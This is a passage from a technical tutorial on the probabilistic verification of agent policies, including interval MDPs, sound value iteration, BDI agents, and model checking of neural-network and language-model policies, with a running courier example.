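An MDP with such intervals in place of exact probabilities is called an interval MDP. It is the most common kind of robust MDP, a model that uses sets of possible distributions. Suilen and colleagues survey this family of models. To get a guarantee, the engineer assumes that an opponent, usually called "nature", picks the most harmful values the intervals allow.

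The three probabilities must add up to 1, so nature can't set them all to their upper ends. Suilen and colleagues describe a sorting method that finds the worst combination. It first sets each next state's probability to its lower end, which uses up 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.62 = 0.82 and leaves 0.18. It then hands out the remainder from the worst state to the best, raising each probability no further than its upper end. "Damaged" is the worst and rises by 0.08 to its upper end of 0.10. "Corridor" is the next worst, since the courier may still damage the parcel there, and it gets the last 0.10, which brings it to 0.28. "Delivered" stays at 0.62. The worst-case probability of damage on the route is 0.10 / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.14.

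In a larger model, nobody knows at the outset how bad each state is. Robust value iteration finds out by repetition. For a fixed policy π and a failure probability V, it applies

V(s) ← max over μ in P(s, π(s)) of Σ_s′ μ(s′) · V(s′)

to every state that isn't final, where P(s, π(s)) is the set of distributions that the intervals allow and V is fixed at 1 in the unsafe states. Each round uses the sorting method with the current values, until they stop changing. If the policy is still open, the algorithm also picks the action with the smallest worst case in each state. Policies chosen in this way tend to avoid actions with little data, because wide intervals have bad worst cases. Both PRISM and Storm can solve interval MDPs.

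The true value therefore lies between the values under the most harmful and the most favourable choices, a guarantee that Badings (2025) states as a "sandwich lemma" in his thesis *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*. With learned intervals, it holds with the chosen confidence, here 95%.

The worst case rises from 0.12 to 0.14 because the probability of staying is now unknown as well. But staying only postpones the outcome, since every visit to the corridor ends in delivery or damage. In the log, 10 of 150 visits ended in damage, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.032 to 0.119. This single interval bounds the probability of damage on the route directly, without an estimate of how often the courier stays. The probabilities in the start row don't need to be estimated either, as long as the courier eventually reaches the corridor. Meggendorfer and colleagues use the same idea to avoid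 allocating part of the permitted error to probabilities that can't affect the answer.

If some intervals include zero, the courier's chances of leaving the corridor might all be zero. In the worst case it then stays there forever, so the guaranteed probability of delivery is 0. For requirements more complex than reaching a state, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that verification with such intervals resembles a game and requires special automata. Engineers who know that a transition exists can replace its lower bound of zero with a small positive number.

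### Using causes that several transitions share

An interval MDP treats each row of transition probabilities as a separate unknown. The worst case can therefore combine a slippery floor in one state with a dry floor in the next, even if both states share the same floor. This independence between rows, called rectangularity, keeps the calculation fast but often makes the result too pessimistic.

Schnitzer and colleagues instead start from a parametric MDP, in which the transition probabilities are formulas with shared unknowns. Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. They learn an interval for each transition probability and keep only the values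 of θ₁ and θ₂ that fit all the intervals.

The courier can benefit in the same way. Suppose each flight of stairs damages the parcel with probability θ, and the short route has two flights while the corridor has one. The engineer approximates the two damage probabilities as 2θ and θ, and has recorded 200 damages in 2,000 steps on the short route. Dividing the permitted error between the two intervals gives 0.085 to 0.116 for the short route, so θ lies between about 0.043 and 0.058. With the probability of staying again fixed at 0.25, the probability of damage on the long route is at most 0.058 / 0.75 ≈ 0.077, which establishes the limit of 0.08 without any extra steps in the corridor.

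This is only as good as the assumption about the stairs, which the data can sometimes refute. If the courier had damaged the parcel in only 40 of the 2,000 steps, the data from the short route would limit θ to at most 0.014, while the data from the corridor would require at least 0.022. No value would fit both, a contradiction that separate intervals would not reveal. Schnitzer and colleagues treat such an empty set of possible values as evidence against the model, since a correct model produces one with a probability no greater than the permitted error.

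The experiments used 100,000 sampled runs from each benchmark and required 99.9% confidence. For the smallest Mars rover model, with 191,868 states, ordinary intervals placed the best policy's success probability between 0 and 0.797. Using the shared unknowns narrowed this range to 0.488–0.515 and increased the computation time from 92 to 115 seconds. For the smallest aircraft model, the range shrank from 0.67–0.814 to 0.719–0.767. The formulas in these benchmarks were correct by construction, so the results show how much correct formulas narrow the ranges, but not how often engineers get the formulas right.

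Solving such models exactly is hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues compute slightly larger sets that are easier to handle and still contain every plausible model. The tightest version did not finish within the two-hour limit on any of the three rover models.

### A probability distribution over the unknown values

An interval treats all the values inside it alike, although 0.05 fits the courier's data much better than 0.09. The Bayesian approach gives each value a weight. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the engineer believes before seeing the data, and updates it with Bayes' rule. If every damage probability is equally plausible at first, the updated distribution after s damaging steps and f harmless ones is Beta(s + 1, f + 1).

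In *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, Belzner and Gabor (2017) tested this approach on an agent that checks its own plans. The agent has a plan of 10 moves on a 10 × 10 grid with one obstacle for every five free squares. Each move fails with an unknown probability, and a failed move takes the agent in the opposite direction. The agent has seen the outcomes of only 10 moves. It should accept the plan if the probability of hitting fewer than three obstacles is at least 0.9.

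Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a failure probability from the distribution that the 10 observations support.
2. Simulate the plan once with that failure probability.
3. Use the result to update a second distribution, for the probability that the plan meets the requirement.
4. Stop when at least 95% of this second distribution lies above 0.9 (accept) or below it (reject).

Belzner and Gabor also ran a version that always uses the observed failure rate, such as 0.2 after two failures in 10 moves. It wrongly accepted plans more often than the permitted 5%. The Bayesian version stayed within the limit for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

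The test favoured the algorithm, however, because Belzner and Gabor drew the true failure probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, which matches a prior that treats every value as equally plausible. They acknowledge that the error bound may depend closely on the prior. The 95% confidence also applies to the algorithm's estimate of the average success probability, not to the plan's true success probability. Suppose the observations leave a 92% chance that a plan always works and an 8% chance that it never does. The average is 0.92, so with enough simulations the algorithm will probably accept the plan, despite an 8% chance that this is a mistake.

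For the courier, a uniform prior and 10 damages in 200 steps give a Beta(11, 191) posterior for d. The long route meets its limit if d is at most 0.06, which has a probability of about 0.67 under this posterior. This is more informative than the verdict "not established", and a company could use it to decide whether another 2,000 steps are worth collecting. But an engineer who starts from Beta(2, 98), a prior centred on a damage rate of 2%, gets a probability of about 0.95 from the same log. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an arbitrary unknown system, though they accept the method where a prior is known.

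A prior is easiest to defend when the unknown quantity actually varies and there are records of how it varies. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather. An engineer can use past weather data to estimate a distribution over conditions, then compute the probability that the drone flies safely on a random day. That probability depends on whether the drone can observe the weather before choosing its policy or must use one policy for all conditions.

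Parker describes a 2025 method that doesn't require the distribution in advance. It learns from runs in several environments, each with its own unknown probabilities, and bounds the risk that a policy performs below its stated level in a new environment. A company with couriers in fifty buildings could use this to choose a policy for the fifty-first, provided the new building resembles the others as much as they resemble one another.

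## Computing the success probability of a plan or a small policy

Once a policy settles which route the courier takes, its success probability follows from a few equations. The same method works for much larger models and has four steps:

1. Fix the policy, so that every state has a single distribution over next states.
2. Beginning at the start state, build only the states that the policy can reach.
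3. Write one equation for each of these states.
4. Solve the equations.

In step 2, a program keeps a list of states to examine. It takes a state from the list, runs the policy to get an action, looks up the possible next states in the model and adds any new ones to the list. It repeats this until the list is empty. If the courier always takes the short route, the program never adds the corridor.

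The unknown in each equation is V(s), the success probability of a run that begins in state s. V is 1 in the goal states. It is 0 in the unsafe states and in any state from which no path leads to the goal. In every other state,

V(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) · V(s′)

so a state's success probability is the average over its next states, weighted by how likely each one is. The failure probability obeys the same equation, except that V is 1 in the unsafe states and 0 wherever no path leads to one.

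### Solving the courier example

On the short route there is one unknown:

V(start) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × V(start)

Moving the last term to the left gives 0.9 × V(start) = 0.8, so the courier delivers the parcel with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. It damages the parcel with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111.

The long route has two unknowns. If the rival stays away,

V(corridor) = 0.7 + 0.25 × V(corridor)

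V(start) = 0.1 × V(start) + 0.9 × V(corridor)

The first equation gives 0.7/0.75, or about 0.933. The second gives the same value for start, because returning there only delays the courier. The probability of damage is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067.

The requirement was a success probability of at least 0.9 and a damage probability of at most 0.08. The long route meets both limits and the short route misses both. Without a deadline, these probabilities depend only on the ratio of delivery to damage probability at each step. That ratio is 8 to 1 on the short route and 14 to 1 in the corridor, so the corridor has the higher success probability even though a single step there delivers the parcel with probability 0.7, compared with 0.8 on the short route.

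In larger models, the states usually depend on each other in cycles, so the program has to solve all the equations together. In matrix form they are x = Ax + b, where A holds the probabilities of moving between the undecided states and b holds the probabilities of reaching the goal in one step. The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹b. Gaussian elimination finds it, but the number of operations can grow with the cube of the number of states, so model checkers often approximate the solution by iteration.

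### Value iteration and deadlines

Value iteration starts with V = 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. Each round updates every V(s) by putting the previous round's values into the right-hand side of its equation. After k rounds, V(s) is exactly the probability of success within k steps, so the method can also compute the probability of meeting a deadline.

| Steps allowed | Short route | Long route |
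| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.8505 |
| 4 | 0.8888 | 0.9119 |
| no limit | 0.8889 | 0.9333 |

With a deadline of three steps, the short route is more likely to succeed because the long route uses one step to reach the corridor, but neither route's success probability reaches 0.9. With four steps, the long route is more likely to succeed, and its probability is at least 0.9.

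The best choice therefore depends on the time left. A courier with four steps should set out on the long route, but if the first step leads back to start, it should switch to the short one. This policy succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.91875 + 0.1 × 0.888 ≈ 0.916, where 0.91875 is the probability of delivering from the corridor within three steps, compared with 0.912 for sticking to the long route. The switching policy needs a countdown of the steps left in the state. Gross et al. (2026) point out in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that when there is no deadline, a memoryless deterministic policy is enough to get the highest possible probability of reaching a goal.

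### Knowing when to stop

Without a deadline, value iteration could run forever, so the program needs a stopping rule. The obvious rule, stopping when the values hardly change, can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a machine takes many small control steps. At each step, it finishes its job with probability 0.0000005, breaks something with the same probability, and otherwise continues. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of damage is 0.5. Value iteration starts its estimate of this probability at 0 and reaches 0.0000005 after one round. If the program stops when no value changes by more than 0.000001, it stops after that round and reports almost no risk. If it instead stops when the relative change is no more than 0.000001, it runs for about 700,000 rounds and reports 0.25, half the true value.

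The last change in the values shows how fast they are moving, but not how far they are from the solution. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that value iteration approaches the solution only from below, so any error is an underestimate. Underestimating a success probability is merely pessimistic, but underestimating a damage probability can let an unsafe agent pass.

Until about a decade ago, popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule and could stop far from the true result, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Two groups then independently found the same solution, according to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023). The program runs a second iteration from above, starting with V = 1 in every state except those whose value is known to be 0. The true value always lies between the two iterations' values, and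 the program stops when they are close enough.

For damage on the long route, the two iterations give these values at start:

| Round | From below | From above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.072 |

After the fifth round the upper value is below 0.08, which proves that the long route meets the damage limit, even though neither value is exact yet. For the slow machine, the first round gives a lower value of 0.0000005 and an upper value of 0.9999995. These are far apart, so the program continues.

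The upper values don't always come down. Suppose the courier may also wait at start indefinitely, and the program is looking for the best policy. The equation for start then takes the maximum over all actions, including waiting, which leads back to start with probability 1. Every value from 0.933 to 1 solves this equation, so the iteration from above stays at 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states that, for the two iterations to meet, the model must contain no group of states, apart from the final states, in which an agent can circulate forever. Programs can satisfy this condition by first merging each such group into a single state.

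Another way to get an upper bound is to guess one and check it with a single round. Suppose the guess for damage is 0.07 at both start and corridor. One round changes the corridor's value to 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.07 = 0.0675 and leaves start at 0.07. Since neither value has gone up, 0.07 is a valid upper bound for both. A guess of 0.06 fails the check because the corridor's value rises to 0.065. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) uses this check in a method that runs ordinary value iteration, guesses a bound slightly above the result, and continues if the check fails. The method adds only moderate effort on most existing case studies, though difficult models may need many retries.

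### Agents that choose among stored plans

The courier has one parcel and one decision to make, but many agents have several tasks at once and switch between them. Such agents often use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the tasks it should respond to, and intentions are the plans it is carrying out. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition under which it applies, and a list of steps. If a plan fails, the agent looks in the library for another plan that applies to the same event, a process called failure recovery.

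A BDI agent repeatedly chooses which event to handle, which plan to use for it and which intention to advance next. Even if all the plans in its library are correct, the agent can fail by advancing them in a bad order, and ordinary tests are unlikely to try every order.

In *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (2023), Archibald, Calder and colleagues at the University of Glasgow turn BDI agents into Markov chains. They use Can, a small language that captures the common features of BDI programming languages. A state of the chain consists of the waiting events, the agent's beliefs and the partly executed plans. Each Can rule that can apply in a state becomes a transition, and an action with several possible outcomes gets one transition for each, with its probability. They write these rules as changes to bigraphs, which are diagrams of nested and linked parts. Their program BigraphER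 applies the rules repeatedly to list every reachable state, and PRISM then computes the probability of success.

In their example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage. The first spoils after 10 of the agent's steps and the second after 14. A cheap bag fails in 10% of cases and is an option only while at least three steps remain. An expensive bag never fails. The robot's success depends almost entirely on how it decides which product to work on:

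| Rule for choosing the next product | Both products succeed | Typical result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| most urgent first | 0 | the second product always spoils |
| first in, first out | 0 | the first product always spoils |
| alternate between them | 0 | the first product always spoils |
| random, weighted by urgency | 0.06 | usually only one of them succeeds |
| the same, giving way to products not yet packed or spoiled | 0.51 | about half the time both succeed, otherwise almost always only the second |
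| the same, corrected for the steps still needed | 0.97 | both succeed |

When the robot works on the most urgent product, it carries the first product all the way to storage while the second one spoils. Varying the choice of bag made much less difference, raising the best result only from 0.97 to 0.98. Archibald and colleagues conclude that the choice of intention matters more than the choice of plan. The finding covers one robot with two products, and the last rule in the table relies on a number of steps tailored to this task.

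The designers chose all these rules. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by the same group, leaves the choices open, which makes the model an MDP, and uses the model checker to find the best and worst strategies. It also makes the bags less reliable. Wrapping and moving each fail with probability 0.3 with a cheap bag and 0.1 with an expensive one. PRISM computes a minimum success probability of 0 and a maximum of 0.6561 for both products.

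The highest success probability is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, for four actions that each succeed with probability 0.9. If the robot has to use at least one cheap bag, the maximum is 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969. This arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to establish that some order of steps gets both products wrapped in time. PRISM finds such an order, which is to wrap both products before moving either. With two cheap bags the maximum is 0, so no order works.

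Their second example is a rover that has to visit two sites, do an experiment at each and return to base. Every movement succeeds, so one might expect the mission to succeed too. The model checker finds a minimum success probability of 0 and a maximum of 1. One way to fail is the following:

1. The rover drives to site 1.
2. Before doing the experiment, it takes up the task for site 2 and drives there.
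3. It returns to the first task, finds itself in the wrong place, and drives back to site 1.
4. It returns to the second task. The plan for getting from site 1 to site 2 has already failed once, and Can discards failed plans. No other plan applies, so the rover gives up on site 2.

Failure recovery, which is meant to prevent failures, causes the failure here. A designer can avoid the problem by having the rover finish one site before starting the next, or by using a language that keeps failed plans. Storm's first strategy with success probability 1 included unnecessary trips because the only goal was to maximise that probability. When Archibald and colleagues also asked for the shortest distance, Storm produced the simple schedule.

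These checks are done at design time, whereas a monitor has to work with the situation the agent is in while running. The models also measure time in agent steps rather than seconds, and the environment changes only when the agent acts. The models would have to be extended to represent a product that warms up faster on a hot day.

### Querying a trained network

Building the chain requires only the policy's action in each state. A program can get that action by running a trained network, even though the network isn't readable like a plan library. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that does this. The tool trains policies by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in environments that Storm can also read. To check a trained policy, Storm calls the network whenever it needs an action.

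COOL-MC builds the model as in step 2 above, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026). It starts in the initial state, queries the policy in every state it reaches, and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to. The number of layers and neurons affects only how long each query takes, but the number of states matters much more. A single policy may reach only a small part of the environment, so the check can be feasible even when the full MDP is too large to build, as *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) argues. A controller for a real drone, with continuous positions and speeds, has too many states to list, so it needs bounds on the success probability instead.

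Some trained policies are randomised. The original COOL-MC handled them by keeping only the most probable action in each state, which can hide a violation. Suppose the courier chooses the long route with probability 0.51 and the short one with 0.49 every time it is at start. Keeping only the likelier action leaves the long route, which passes with a damage probability of 0.067. The actual policy has a damage probability of

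(0.49 × 0.1 + 0.51 × 0.9 × 0.0667) / 0.9 ≈ 0.088

and fails. It still delivers with probability 0.912, so a check of the success limit alone wouldn't catch the problem. The courier would have to choose the long route at least 70% of the time to stay within the damage limit.

The extension by Gross and Spieker includes every action with a probability above zero, weighted as in the formula for the induced chain. In their climbing game, this changed the collision probability from 0 to 1, but it also raised the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In a game about avoiding two moving obstacles, the time rose from 1.5 to 1,325 seconds, while the probability of a collision within 100 steps stayed at 0.84.

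In all three of their games, the randomised policy reached exactly as many states as the complete model contains, as one would expect from a network that gives every action at least a tiny probability. Building only the reachable states then saves nothing and adds thousands of queries to the network. Storm needed just 0.4 seconds for the complete climbing game without a policy, but it then computes the worst case over all policies rather than the risk of the trained one.

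### Querying a language model in every state

A language model can take the place of the trained network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, added two translators to COOL-MC. An encoder I turns the state into a prompt that explains the task and asks for the name of one action. A parser O extracts the action from the reply and falls back on a default if it finds none. With f for the language model, the policy is

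π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and parser. A different wording of the prompt makes a different policy.

They tested five small open models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In Taxi, the agent must avoid running out of fuel, and in Stock Market, it must trade without going bankrupt. The table compares the models' failure probabilities with those of a policy trained by deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method.

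| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, Mistral's probability of reaching the goal is 0, although it has no risk of falling in and so does better than the trained policy on that measure. Its chain has only four states, while any path from the start to the goal crosses at least seven cells. The chain's ten transitions fit an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge. Similarly, a bankruptcy probability of 0 in Stock Market is little evidence of skill, since a trader that never buys anything can't go bankrupt. Gross and colleagues do not report how likely the models were to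 reach a goal.

The other four models did hardly better on Frozen Lake than an agent that moves at random, which falls into the water with probability 0.986, as calculated by solving the equations for random movement. The DQN policy, by contrast, appears to be optimal for reaching the goal. The highest achievable success probability on this lake is 14/17, or about 0.824, which leaves a probability of 0.176 of falling in.

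The Taxi results are less informative. For four of the models, the chain has 11 states and 11 transitions, so every state has exactly one successor, and a single test run would have been enough to show whether the result was 0 or 1. The comparison with DQN is also uneven, because the language models were prompted only to drive to the fuel station, whereas the DQN training also rewarded picking up and delivering passengers. DeepSeek's 0 comes from a chain of six states in which two of its replies contained no valid action, so the parser's default may partly explain that result.

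The largest of these models has seven billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models available in 2026. The limits of the method matter more. Each query contains only the current state. If the state also had to include the agent's last ten actions, each chosen from four options, there could be about a million states for every position on the grid. Queries are also slow. DeepSeek, which reasons at length before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. At that rate, the 8,192 states of the climbing game would take 85 days. Someone also has to model the environment as an MDP first, which is much harder for an office with email and a web browser than for a grid.

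Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. They ran the models in Ollama, which did not expose the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). A deployed model that samples its replies follows a randomised policy, so the exact result for one seed puts no limit on its risk.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a second tool by the same three researchers, which works directly with those token probabilities. It models the writing of a text as a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far. To keep the chain small, the tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step, until it reaches a set number of tokens or a set share of the probability, and sends everything else to a single final state. For Mistral 7B and the opening "The player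 won because", it computed a probability of 0.0365 that the next five tokens lean towards male terms. This took 255,085 states and more than 13 hours. At each step, the tool could drop up to 20% of the probability, or more if it reached its limit of 15 candidate tokens first. Over five tokens, the dropped share can exceed 67%, so 0.0365 is a lower bound and the true probability could be far higher.

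## Bounding the failure probability of a neural network policy

Querying a network in every state works only if a program can list the states. Suppose a drone's state consists of six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. If the program rounds each number to one of 100 values, there are 100⁶ states, or a trillion, and querying them all at a million per second would take more than eleven days. The result would also hold only for a model of the drone with rounded states. The real drone passes through states in between, where the network may choose a different action.

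A controller is much easier to check from a single start state. If it runs for seven steps with two possible outcomes per step, it has at most 2⁷ = 128 different runs, and a program can follow them all. But as Bacci and Parker pointed out in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), verification usually has to cover a whole region of start states, which contains infinitely many.

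Verifiers therefore group similar states and prove properties of each group as a whole. A model with one abstract state for each group is an abstraction of the original model. The abstraction usually gives a bound on the failure probability instead of the exact value. The bound is sound if the true probability can't exceed it under the stated assumptions.

Suppose the courier's network also receives the weight of the load, which is between 0 and 10 kg. The courier takes the long route if the load weighs more than 4 kg and the short route otherwise. The rival stays away, and the transition probabilities are the same for all loads.

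If the verifier groups all loads into one abstract start state, the network takes the short route for some loads and the long route for the others. The verifier has to allow for both routes, and the worse one gives a damage bound of 0.111, above the limit of 0.08. Splitting the group at 4 kg lowers the bound to 0.067 for the heavy loads, which meets the limit. The bound for the light loads stays at 0.111, and the network does exceed the limit for those loads.

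The tightness of the bounds depends on where the verifier splits the loads. If it splits at 5 kg, loads between 4 and 5 kg get a bound of 0.111 even though the network takes the long route with them. If it splits at 3 kg, neither group gets a bound below 0.111, because the heavier group still contains some loads that go by the short route. All these bounds are sound, but some are too pessimistic to be useful. A real network has a complicated decision boundary that nobody knows in advance, so much of the work is finding good splits.

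### Boxes of states over a limited number of steps

The 2020 method of Bacci and Parker uses boxes, which give each state variable a lower and an upper limit. It applies to networks that always choose the same action in the same state, and it has five steps:

1. Start with boxes that cover all the possible start states.
2. Bound the network's output over each box. If the bounds show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, keep it. If they don't settle the question, cut the box in half and try again.
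3. For each piece, compute a new box that contains every state the action can lead to.
4. Repeat this for the new boxes until the time horizon is reached. A box that touches a failure state counts as a failure.
5. Solve the resulting MDP for the largest failure probability.

The program bounds the network's output by passing intervals through the layers. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, load − 4). For loads between 5 and 10 kg, its output lies between 1 and 6, so the neuron is always active. For loads between 3 and 5 kg, the output lies between 0 and 1, and the program can't determine whether the neuron is active until it cuts the box into smaller ones.

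Although the policy is fixed, the MDP in step 5 still has open choices because the real state could be anywhere in a box. Taking the worst choice every time gives an upper bound on the failure probability for every state in the box.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on two networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, one that balances a pendulum and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each action had a 0.2 probability of being carried out twice. With a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum required about 160,000 abstract states, which rose to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting them further. The cart required about 75,000. The runs took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. For some regions of start states, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0, which proves that the controller can't fail from there within seven steps.

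### Bounding the probabilities of a randomised policy

A randomised policy's action probabilities change gradually from state to state, so there are no regions where it always takes the same action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore computes a range for each action's probability within a group of states and uses these ranges as the transition probabilities of an interval MDP.

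The network's last layer gives each action a score, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of an action with score z₁ is e^z₁ divided by the sum of e^z over all actions. The program solves two mixed-integer linear programs to find the highest and lowest possible score of each action in a group. These are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables record whether each neuron is active, so the difficulty can grow quickly with the size of the network.

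Suppose the courier's network is randomised, and for loads between 6 and 8 kg the long route scores between 1.0 and 1.6 and the short route between 0.2 and 0.6. The highest probability of the long route combines its highest score with the lowest score of the short route:

e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.80

The lowest value, about 0.60, comes from combining scores of 1.0 and 0.6. (The formula in the 2022 paper has 1 minus the other action's lowest score at this point, which must be a misprint because it would give 0.69 here, too low for an upper bound.) The two extreme scores may never occur with the same load, in which case the range is wider than necessary but still sound.

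If the courier chooses the long route with probability p at start, it damages the parcel with probability (0.1 − 0.04p) / 0.9. The worst value in the range, p = 0.60, gives a bound of 0.084, just over the limit. Suppose the program then splits the group at 7 kg and finds that p ranges from 0.60 to 0.70 for the lighter half and from 0.70 to 0.80 for the heavier half. The bound for the heavier half is 0.08, which meets the limit, but the bound for the lighter half is still 0.084.

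The program keeps splitting groups of states until every action's probability range within each group is at most a chosen width. To choose each split, it samples 1,000 states from the group and looks for the cut that best separates states where an action has a high probability from those where it has a low one.

In one of the three experiments, a network controls the acceleration of a car that follows another. Failure means a collision within seven steps. The table shows six of the bounds that Bacci and Parker obtained for this network.

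| Shape of the groups | Widest permitted range | Reuse of earlier groups | Bound on collision | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| octagons | 0.5 | no | 0.12 | 52 |
| rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 64 |
| rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |

"Reuse" means that the program replaces a new group with an earlier, larger one that contains it, which saves time but loses precision. All six bounds are correct, so the true probability is at most 0.031. Someone who saw only the last row might reject the network for no good reason. The method gives no lower bound, so it can't prove that a policy is unsafe.

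The limited horizon is a more serious restriction. In the car experiment, the gap at the start is between 3 and 10 metres, the car in front drives at 28 m/s, and the car behind starts at 26 to 32 m/s. The network can slow the car behind by at most 1 m/s². At 32 m/s, that car would close the gap by 8 metres before matching the speed of the one in front, so with a gap of 3 metres it will crash after about 0.84 seconds whatever the network does. If the start region includes this combination, the bound of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before the crash.

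Longer horizons are harder to verify because each step creates new groups, and each new group is slightly larger than the set of states it covers. This excess builds up until the groups overlap with the unsafe region. Within a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for the cars and six for a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The bound on the failure probability was 0 for the ball with octagons, and 0.057 for the pendulum. Only the policy is random in these models, since the environment responds deterministically to every action.

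### Splitting where a counterexample turns out to be false

Many planning tasks have no natural time limit, and their states consist of whole numbers, such as the number of blocks on a table. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verify policies for tasks of this type. They group states by predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "load ≤ 4". Two states belong to the same group if every predicate has the same answer in both. The algorithm finds suitable predicates by itself:

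1. Begin with one predicate, which separates unsafe states from the others.
2. Build the abstraction. It includes a transition if at least one real state in the group has that transition and the network picks the corresponding action there.
3. Compute the largest failure probability in the abstraction. If it is within the limit, the policy is safe.
4. If not, take the start group and the worst-case choices that exceed the limit. Together they form an abstract counterexample. Check whether real runs could produce it.
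5. If they could, the policy is unsafe. If they couldn't, the counterexample is spurious. Add predicates that rule it out and return to step 2.

This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Steps 2 and 4 use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints encode every neuron in the network.

Suppose the courier's damage limit of 0.08 applies to loads of 5 to 10 kg, in whole kilograms, and the abstraction so far distinguishes places but not loads. In the abstract start state, the courier can take the short route and damage the parcel at once with probability 0.1, so this path alone exceeds the limit. The solver searches for a load between 5 and 10 kg with which the network takes the short route, and finds none. The path is in the abstraction only because these loads are grouped with lighter ones, such as 3 kg.

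The algorithm adds a predicate, such as "load ≤ 3", that separates the 3 kg load from the heavy loads. The remaining group still contains the 4 kg load, so a similar counterexample leads the algorithm to add "load ≤ 4". The heavy loads then have their own abstract start state, with a damage bound of 0.067, and the policy passes.

A single path to an unsafe state is a complete counterexample in a model without probabilities, but in a probabilistic model it may take thousands of paths for their combined probability to exceed the limit. The algorithm collects these paths in order of probability. A path can be spurious because the environment doesn't allow it or because the network would choose another action. Even if each path is possible on its own, the counterexample as a whole can still be spurious, because the paths may need different start states.

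Suppose a courier takes the stairs or the lift with probability 0.5 each. A heavy load gets damaged with probability 0.1 on the stairs and never in the lift, while a light load gets damaged with probability 0.1 in the lift and never on the stairs. If the abstraction doesn't distinguish loads, the worst case adds both risks and gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. Each path to damage is possible for some load, but no load can take both, so the true probability is 0.05 for every load. To fix this, the algorithm finds a start state for each path and adds predicates that separate these states.

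To save time, the algorithm first checks a counterexample against the environment alone, and checks it with the network only if it passes that test. One of the checks with the network is approximate and can miss a real counterexample, which may cause unnecessary splitting but not a wrong verdict. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, because there are finitely many states and each refinement separates at least two of them. In practice, it may run out of time or memory first.

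A second version of the algorithm doesn't need a limit set in advance. It moves the limit up or down in steps of 0.05 and narrows an interval around the largest failure probability. Unlike the box methods, it also gives a lower bound, since a real counterexample proves that the policy fails at least that often.

### What predicate abstraction has achieved so far

Vinzent and colleagues tested the second version on 32 combinations of task and policy. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and transporting packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

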